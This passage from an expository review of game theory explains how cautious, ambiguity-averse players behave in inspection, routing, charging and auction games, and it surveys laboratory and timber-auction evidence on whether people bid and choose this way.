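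Both players randomize, so each must make the other indifferent between its two actions. An employer who fears extra shirking is willing to skip inspections only if the employee actually shirks less. So if only the employer hedges, its payoff rises to −1.5 and the employee's stays at 5. If only the employee hedges, the employee earns 5.5 and the employer's payoff does not change. Neither player faces the Cournot firms' dilemma, because hedging changes the other player's behaviour in the hedger's favour.

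Whether hedging leaves players better off can depend on which Nash equilibrium it is compared with. In the paper's free-rider game, two people each decide whether to pay 0.4 for a project worth 1 to each of them, and one contribution is enough. In the Nash equilibrium where both randomize, each contributes with probability 0.6 and has an expected payoff of 0.6. If each hedges against an error of 0.1 in the other's probability, each contributes with probability 0.7 and has an expected payoff of 0.63. But in the equilibria where one person always contributes and the other never does, their payoffs add up to 1.6, more than hedging can achieve when both randomize. If each hedges against an error above 0.4, both always contribute, and their payoffs add up to only 1.2.

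In a routing game, caution can keep players from misusing an extra option. Two drivers choose between an upper and a lower route. If the costs are in minutes, each driver takes 16.7 minutes on average in their worst Nash equilibrium. A new bridge lets them combine the fastest parts of both routes but adds congestion, and the average in the worst Nash equilibrium rises to 17. This is an example of the Braess paradox, in which adding a road slows everyone down. If each driver fears a 10 per cent chance that the other will change route, neither uses the bridge in the corresponding equilibrium, and the average returns to 16.7. But if each prepares for anything the other might do, both could choose the upper route and take 19 minutes each.

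### Shared tasks and crowded markets

*Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026) applies the idea to players who act repeatedly. In one simulation, two players try to move a system to a target in three steps. Each is penalized for its own effort and for any remaining distance from the target. A cautious player imagines an adversary who controls the other player's actions but is penalized for departing from that player's actual strategy.

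In a test that added a random error to player 2's actions, caution reduced player 1's highest costs by much more than it raised the lowest ones. The 95th percentile of player 1's costs fell from 10.80 to 8.12 and the median fell from 1.35 to 1.26, while the 5th percentile rose from 0.04 to 0.32.

When nobody made errors, caution slightly lowered the players' combined cost. Velasevic and colleagues explain that each player works harder in case the other does too little, which brings the system closer to the target. In a one-step version, the players start 3 units from the target, and each player's cost is the square of its own effort plus the square of the remaining distance. Without caution, each makes an effort of 1 and has a cost of 2. If each plans for the other to fall short by 0.3, both make an effort of 1.1 and have a cost of 1.85. If only one is cautious, it makes an effort of 1.2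 and has a cost of 2.25, while the other reduces its effort to 0.9 and has a cost of 1.62. Their combined cost is still lower than without caution, but the cautious player bears more of it, much as firm 1 did when it hedged alone.

Similar effects appear when each player is too small to influence the total. Feik, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games*, simulated 100 electric cars whose owners chose when to charge overnight. Each owner hedged against unexpected changes in total demand. Moderately cautious owners spread their charging over more hours. When the researchers added a two-hour surge in demand at a random time, these owners had lower costs on average and in the worst case.

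In another simulation, electricity had a fixed price in the evening and a price that rose with demand later in the night. Suppose the fixed price is $0.15 and the later price is $0.15 times the share of owners who charge then. Without caution, everyone charges later, which raises that price to $0.15 too. If half moved to the evening, they would still pay $0.15, but the others would pay only $0.075. Cautious owners are more inclined to move because unexpected demand can raise the later price but not the fixed one. Feik and colleagues found that an ε of 1.2 reduced the owners' combined cost to its minimum.

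More caution than this would move too many owners to the evening and waste the cheaper electricity. In the first simulation, too, owners with an ε of 4 spread their charging almost evenly across the available hours, including those when other demand was high. Caution therefore helps these owners only up to a point. Feik and colleagues leave open which games have this effect.

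## Whether people and firms play this way

To test whether anyone behaves like the cautious players in these models, researchers need games in which caution visibly changes behavior. They have mostly used auctions, where a cautious bidder should often bid more, and matrix games, where the payoffs fit in a small table and a cautious player should choose a safe action.

### A prediction about bids

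In a first-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins the object and pays that bid. Suppose two bidders each know their own value for the object, which is between 0 and 1, but not their rival's. The chance that the rival's value is below x is x^a, and the bidders know only that a is between 1 and 2. A higher a makes high values more likely.

Let b(x) be the rival's bid when its value is x, and suppose that b rises with x. A bidder with value v who bids b(x) wins if the rival's value is below x, so its expected profit is

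(v − b(x)) · x^a.

For any x between 0 and 1, x^a is lowest when a = 2. A bidder who prepares for the worst distribution therefore acts as if it knew that a = 2.

To find the equilibrium for a given a, set the derivative with respect to x to zero:

a · (v − b(x)) · x^(a−1) = b′(x) · x^a.

If both bidders follow the same rule, the best choice must be x = v, so v·b′(v) = a·(v − b(v)). The solution with b(0) = 0 is

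b(v) = v · a/(a + 1).

A Bayesian who is certain that a = 1 bids half its value, while a worst-case bidder bids two thirds. Raising a bid by 1 per cent raises the chance of winning by about 1 per cent if a = 1 and about 2 per cent if a = 2, so a bidder who fears a strong rival sees more to gain from bidding higher. A Bayesian who gives a = 1 and a = 2 equal weight, and treats its own value as evidence about a, falls in between. It bids about half its value when that value is near 0, rising to 0.60 when the value is 1.

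As in the price-setting game, joint caution lowers the players' profits. The object still goes to the bidder who values it more, but the winner keeps a third of its value instead of half, so expected profits are a third lower whatever the true a is.

Not every kind of ambiguity raises bids. *Empirical Relevance of Ambiguity in First Price Auction Models* (Aryal and Kim, 2015) gives an example in which bidders allow a probability ε that a rival's value comes from some arbitrary distribution. In the worst case, that rival has the highest possible value. This multiplies the chance of winning with any lower bid by 1 − ε, so the best bid does not change. Bidders may therefore dislike ambiguity even if their bids do not respond to it.

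### What cautious bidders mean for a seller

Lo (1998), in *Sealed bid auctions with uncertainty averse bidders*, derived the equilibrium bids of maxmin bidders in a first-price auction and compared them with those in a second-price auction. Bidders do best there by bidding their true value whatever the distribution, so caution doesn't change their bids. If a = 1 in the example, two maxmin bidders pay the seller 4/9 on average in a first-price auction and 1/3 in a second-price one. Bidders who knew that a = 1 would pay 1/3 on average in either auction.

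Lo shows that, under one specification of the ambiguity, the first-price auction Pareto dominates the second-price auction, meaning that it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The same is true in the example. In the worst case, a bidder with value v expects a profit of v³/3 in either auction, and the seller earns more in the first-price auction for any a below 2. But this comparison uses the bidders' worst-case estimates of their profits. If a = 1, each bidder's actual average profit is 1/9 in the first-price auction and 1/6 in the second-price auction.

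A seller can exploit such pessimism further. Bose, Ozdenoren and Pape (2006), in *Optimal auctions with ambiguity*, prove that when bidders face more ambiguity than the seller, the seller can replace any auction with one that fully insures the bidders and earn at least as much. In the example, a seller who knows that a = 1 could ask both bidders for their values and give the object to the one who reports the higher value. A winner who reports v pays v − v³/3, and a loser who reports v receives v³/3. Each bidder then gets a profit of v³/3 whether it wins or loses, the same as its worst-case expected profit before, and has no reason to lie. The seller's average revenue rises from 4/9 to 1/2 because the bidders had undervalued a profit that depended on winning and will give it up for a smaller certain payment.

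The auction format also matters when a seller has several units and each bidder wants one. In *Revenue effects of ambiguity in multi-unit auctions*, Bougt, Ghosh and Liu find that if the set of priors is rich enough, maxmin bidders pay most when each winner pays its own bid and least when every winner pays the highest losing bid.

### Bids in the laboratory

People in first-price auction experiments typically bid above the equilibrium bid for bidders who care only about average profit. Economists had usually explained this overbidding by risk aversion. Salo and Weber (1995), in *Ambiguity Aversion in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, showed that ambiguity aversion could also explain it, by leading bidders to underestimate their chances of winning. They supported this explanation with an analysis of bidding data.

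We cannot tell from high bids alone which explanation is right. If a bidder's utility from a profit of w is w^β, where a β below 1 means risk aversion, the equilibrium bid is v·a/(a + β). A risk-averse bidder with β = 1/2 who knows that a = 1 therefore bids two thirds of its value, the same as the worst-case bidder. Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker point out a similar equivalence for bidders who distort known probabilities. Most of these experiments told participants the distribution of values, so any ambiguity that raised bids in them must have been about how the others would bid.

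A more direct test is to withhold the distribution from some bidders and compare them with the rest. Chen, Katuščák and Ozdenoren (2007), in *Sealed bid auctions with ambiguity*, did this with 160 participants, while an earlier experiment by Salo and Weber had 48. Participants bid in pairs for 30 rounds, with values from 1 to 100. Each value had a 0.7 chance of coming from a low distribution and otherwise came from a high one. The low distribution put values in the lower half of the range three quarters of the time, and the high distribution did so one quarter of the time. Half the participants knew the 0.7 figure, while the others knew only the two distributions.

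In the model Chen and colleagues use, ambiguity-averse bidders give extra weight to the high distribution and raise their bids when their value is in the upper half. Participants in the first-price auctions did not do this. In the first five rounds, with the top value scaled to 1, the seller's average revenue was 0.42 when bidders did not know how likely each distribution was and 0.48 when they did. Over all 30 rounds, the averages were 0.42 and 0.44, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

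Chen and colleagues interpret the lower bids as a sign that the participants liked ambiguity. They also mention a referee's alternative explanation, that someone who is pessimistic about their own values may assume the rival's values are low for the same reason, and so bid less. A Bayesian could also behave this way. When Chen and colleagues fitted a model of Bayesian learning, the average initial belief was a probability of 0.84 for the low distribution.

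The pattern of bids does not fit their model well either. In the first round, the difference was clear only for values in the upper half, as the model implies, but this comparison used just 35 bids. Over the first five rounds, it was clear only in the lower half, where the model implies no difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the prediction of higher bids than for the idea that bidders like ambiguity.

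In the second-price auctions, withholding the probability made no significant difference, as theory predicts. But participants who should have bid their exact values bid 7 to 9 per cent more in the last 20 rounds. Many had therefore not found the best strategy, even though it does not depend on beliefs about the rival.

Sarin and Weber's *Effects of Ambiguity in Market Experiments* (1993) tested ambiguity about the prize. Business students and bank executives traded bets, some with known odds and others with ambiguous ones. Chen and colleagues report that the bets with known odds sold for considerably more. This does not conflict with the prediction for first-price auctions, because a cautious person values an ambiguous prize less but may have to bid more for a prize of known value if the rivals could be strong.

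### Choices in matrix games

In most matrix-game experiments, players know every payoff and are unsure only of what the other player will do. So these experiments test caution about a rival's behaviour, as in the strategically robust equilibrium, more directly than caution about demand.

Ivanov (2011), in *Attitudes to ambiguity in one-shot normal-form games*, classified 22 per cent of participants in the main treatment as ambiguity averse, 46 per cent as neutral and 32 per cent as ambiguity loving. Ivanov used participants' stated beliefs about their opponents to separate attitudes to ambiguity from attitudes to risk, but did not pay them for accurate answers. If participants reported carelessly, some may be misclassified.

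Calford (2017), in *Uncertainty Aversion in Game Theory*, avoided asking about beliefs. Participants first chose between bets on an urn with a known mixture of colours and one with an unknown mixture, and then among lotteries of different riskiness. These choices measured their attitudes to ambiguity and risk. They then played a game in which the row player chooses A, B or C and the column player chooses X or Y, with these payoffs in Canadian dollars:

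| Row player's choice | Row player's payoff against X | Row player's payoff against Y | Column player's payoff from X | Column player's payoff from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 14 | 20 | 12 |
| B | 14 | 25 | 20 | 12 |
| C | 18 | 18 | 12 | 22 |

A row player who cares only about average payoffs and has a single belief about the column player never chooses C, which pays a certain 18, because at least one of A and B is worth 19.50 or more. A column player who realizes this chooses X, and the row player, anticipating X, chooses A. But a row player who thinks that anything could happen values A and B at their worst payoff of 14 and therefore prefers C.

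Of the 206 people who took part in this stage, Calford analysed the 116 who answered the comprehension questions correctly and whose choices clearly showed high or low risk aversion.

| Row player's measured attitudes | Participants | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk aversion, not ambiguity averse | 57 | 74% |
| Low risk aversion, ambiguity averse | 19 | 58% |
| High risk aversion, not ambiguity averse | 18 | 61% |
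| High risk aversion, ambiguity averse | 22 | 41% |

Only the last group differs from the first by more than chance could easily explain. Attitudes to uncertainty evidently affect play, but the estimated effect of ambiguity aversion alone, 16 percentage points among people with low risk aversion, is too imprecise to establish that it has a separate effect. Ambiguity aversion was also more common among people with high risk aversion (55 per cent) than among those with low risk aversion (25 per cent). Calford warns that researchers who measure only one of these attitudes will attribute part of the other's effect to it.

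A quarter of the first group did not choose A, although none of them had shown much caution in the earlier tasks. They may have made mistakes, but Calford suggests that some people may find other people's behaviour ambiguous without feeling the same about an urn. Calford cites an experiment by David Kelsey and Sara le Roux that would fit this, in which participants were more averse to ambiguity in a game than in a bet on a three-colour urn. The opponent also matters. In another study Calford describes, people found the behaviour of grannies more ambiguous than that of game theorists.

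In *Ambiguous games*, Pulford and Colman (2008) let 195 participants choose between two equivalent games with different kinds of uncertainty. In one, the opponent was indifferent between the available strategies, so participants faced known risks. In the other, the opponent could be any of several types, each with a different best strategy. Pulford and Colman present the results as evidence that people are averse to strategic ambiguity. Choosing between games reveals this aversion more directly than choosing a safe action within one game, but it does not show how people play when they cannot avoid the ambiguity.

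Equilibrium also requires players to anticipate their rivals' caution. Calford tested this by showing new participants what an earlier row player had chosen in the preliminary tasks, then having them play as the column player against that person. Among the 77 who saw the opponent's attitudes to both risk and ambiguity and passed the comprehension test, everyone chose X when the opponent had shown neither strong risk aversion nor ambiguity aversion, but only 30 per cent did when the opponent had shown both. Among 38 others who saw only the opponent's attitude to ambiguity, 96 per cent chose X against a neutral opponent and 67 per cent against an averse one.

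People can therefore respond sensibly to a rival's caution when they can observe it. When column players lacked this information, their choices were not clearly related to their guesses about the opponent's attitudes, perhaps because they had little confidence in those guesses. This result is a problem for models that assume every player knows the others' ambiguity sets and attitudes, at least when strangers meet only once.

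### Timber auctions

Students who play once for about $20 may behave differently from firms that bid regularly. The US Forest Service auctions the right to cut timber on public land. Bidders can inspect a tract beforehand, but the timber is hard to appraise, so they may well be unsure how rivals' values are distributed. *Empirical relevance of ambiguity in first-price auctions* (Aryal, Grundl and colleagues, 2018) reports evidence of ambiguity in such auctions in the Pacific Northwest.

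Researchers see bids but not the bidders' values, beliefs or attitudes to risk, so they compare auctions with different numbers of bidders. If the number of bidders is unrelated to their values, the median value is the same in small and large auctions, and any difference between the median bids must be a response to competition.

Suppose that utility is w^β, as before. Let p be the true probability that a rival's value is below some level, and let D(p) be the lowest probability that the bidders consider possible for the same event. In an auction with n bidders, the value at the p-th quantile, below which a share p of all values lie, satisfies

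v(p) = b_n(p) + T(p) / ((n − 1)·g_n(p)), with T(p) = β · D(p)/D′(p).

Here b_n(p) is the bid at the same quantile, and g_n(p) is the density of bids at that point. Both can be estimated from the data. Two auction sizes give two equations, enough to solve for the two unknowns, v(p) and T(p).

In the opening example, suppose that a is really 1 and the bidders act as if it were 2. The median bid is 0.333 with two bidders and 0.4 with three, and the bid densities are 1.5 and 1.25. The equations are then v = 0.333 + T/1.5 and v = 0.4 + T/2.5, which give T = 0.25 and the correct median value, v = 0.5. But T would also be 0.25 if the bidders knew the distribution and had a β of 1/2, so changing the number of bidders does not by itself separate pessimism from risk aversion.

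Aryal and Kim separate them by looking at the lowest values. They assume that the true distribution and the most pessimistic one both have a positive density there. Close to the lowest value, pessimism then multiplies every chance of winning by roughly the same factor, which does not affect bids. The slope of the bids at that point is

(n − 1)/(n − 1 + β),

so it reveals β, and the rest of T(p) reveals D. In an earlier version, Aryal and Kim (2013), in *Empirical Relevance of Ambiguity in First Price Auction Models*, used the highest value instead, assuming that pessimism does not distort bids there.

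The conclusion therefore depends on the form pessimism takes at one end of the distribution, where there may be few bids. The worst-case bidders in the example violate both assumptions, because the distribution with a = 2 has zero density at the bottom and twice the true density at the top. The method also requires the correct form of utility, and it fails if tracts that attract more bidders are also more valuable to each bidder.

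The 2013 version found both risk aversion and ambiguity aversion in timber bids and in an earlier laboratory experiment where values followed a uniform distribution. If the experimenters had announced that distribution, as is usual, the estimated ambiguity aversion must reflect some other distortion. The estimation procedure in the 2015 version also requires D(p) to be no higher than p, so it can detect caution or its absence, but not the optimism that Chen and colleagues inferred.

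Misjudging the bidders could still cost a seller money. In simulations by Aryal and Kim, an analyst who wrongly ignored ambiguity recommended minimum prices that earned the seller about 3 per cent less.

### Predicting players and advising them

A seller who sets a minimum price needs to know how bidders behave, whether or not they behave wisely, and each bidder needs to know how its rivals behave. Evidence from experiments and timber sales can help predict this behaviour, but it cannot show how cautious a bidder should be.

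Suppose that a bidder's value is 0.6 and its rival bids half of its own value. Bidding 0.3 gives an expected profit of 0.18 if a = 1 and 0.108 if a = 2. Bidding 0.4 gives 0.16 and 0.128. The higher bid earns 0.02 less if a = 1 and 0.02 more if a = 2. The better bid depends on how likely the bidder thinks each case is and which loss it can more easily bear, and the bidder can't learn either from data on other people's attitudes to ambiguity.

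People may also be cautious in a way that is not optimal under the theory. In Calford's game, a row player who tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B expects 19.50 whether the column player chooses X or Y. A player who prepares for the worst but does not mind risk would, before the toss, prefer this plan to the certain 18 from C. Someone who chooses C may dislike risk, may judge the plan only after the coin has landed, or may not have noticed that the coin toss is a hedge.

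Al-Najjar and Weinstein treat a choice as rational if the person keeps to it after hearing it analysed, as many of Ellsberg's respondents did. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Calford explained the analysis to participants and let them choose again, so their experiments cannot show whether participants would have kept to their choices or corrected them as mistakes.
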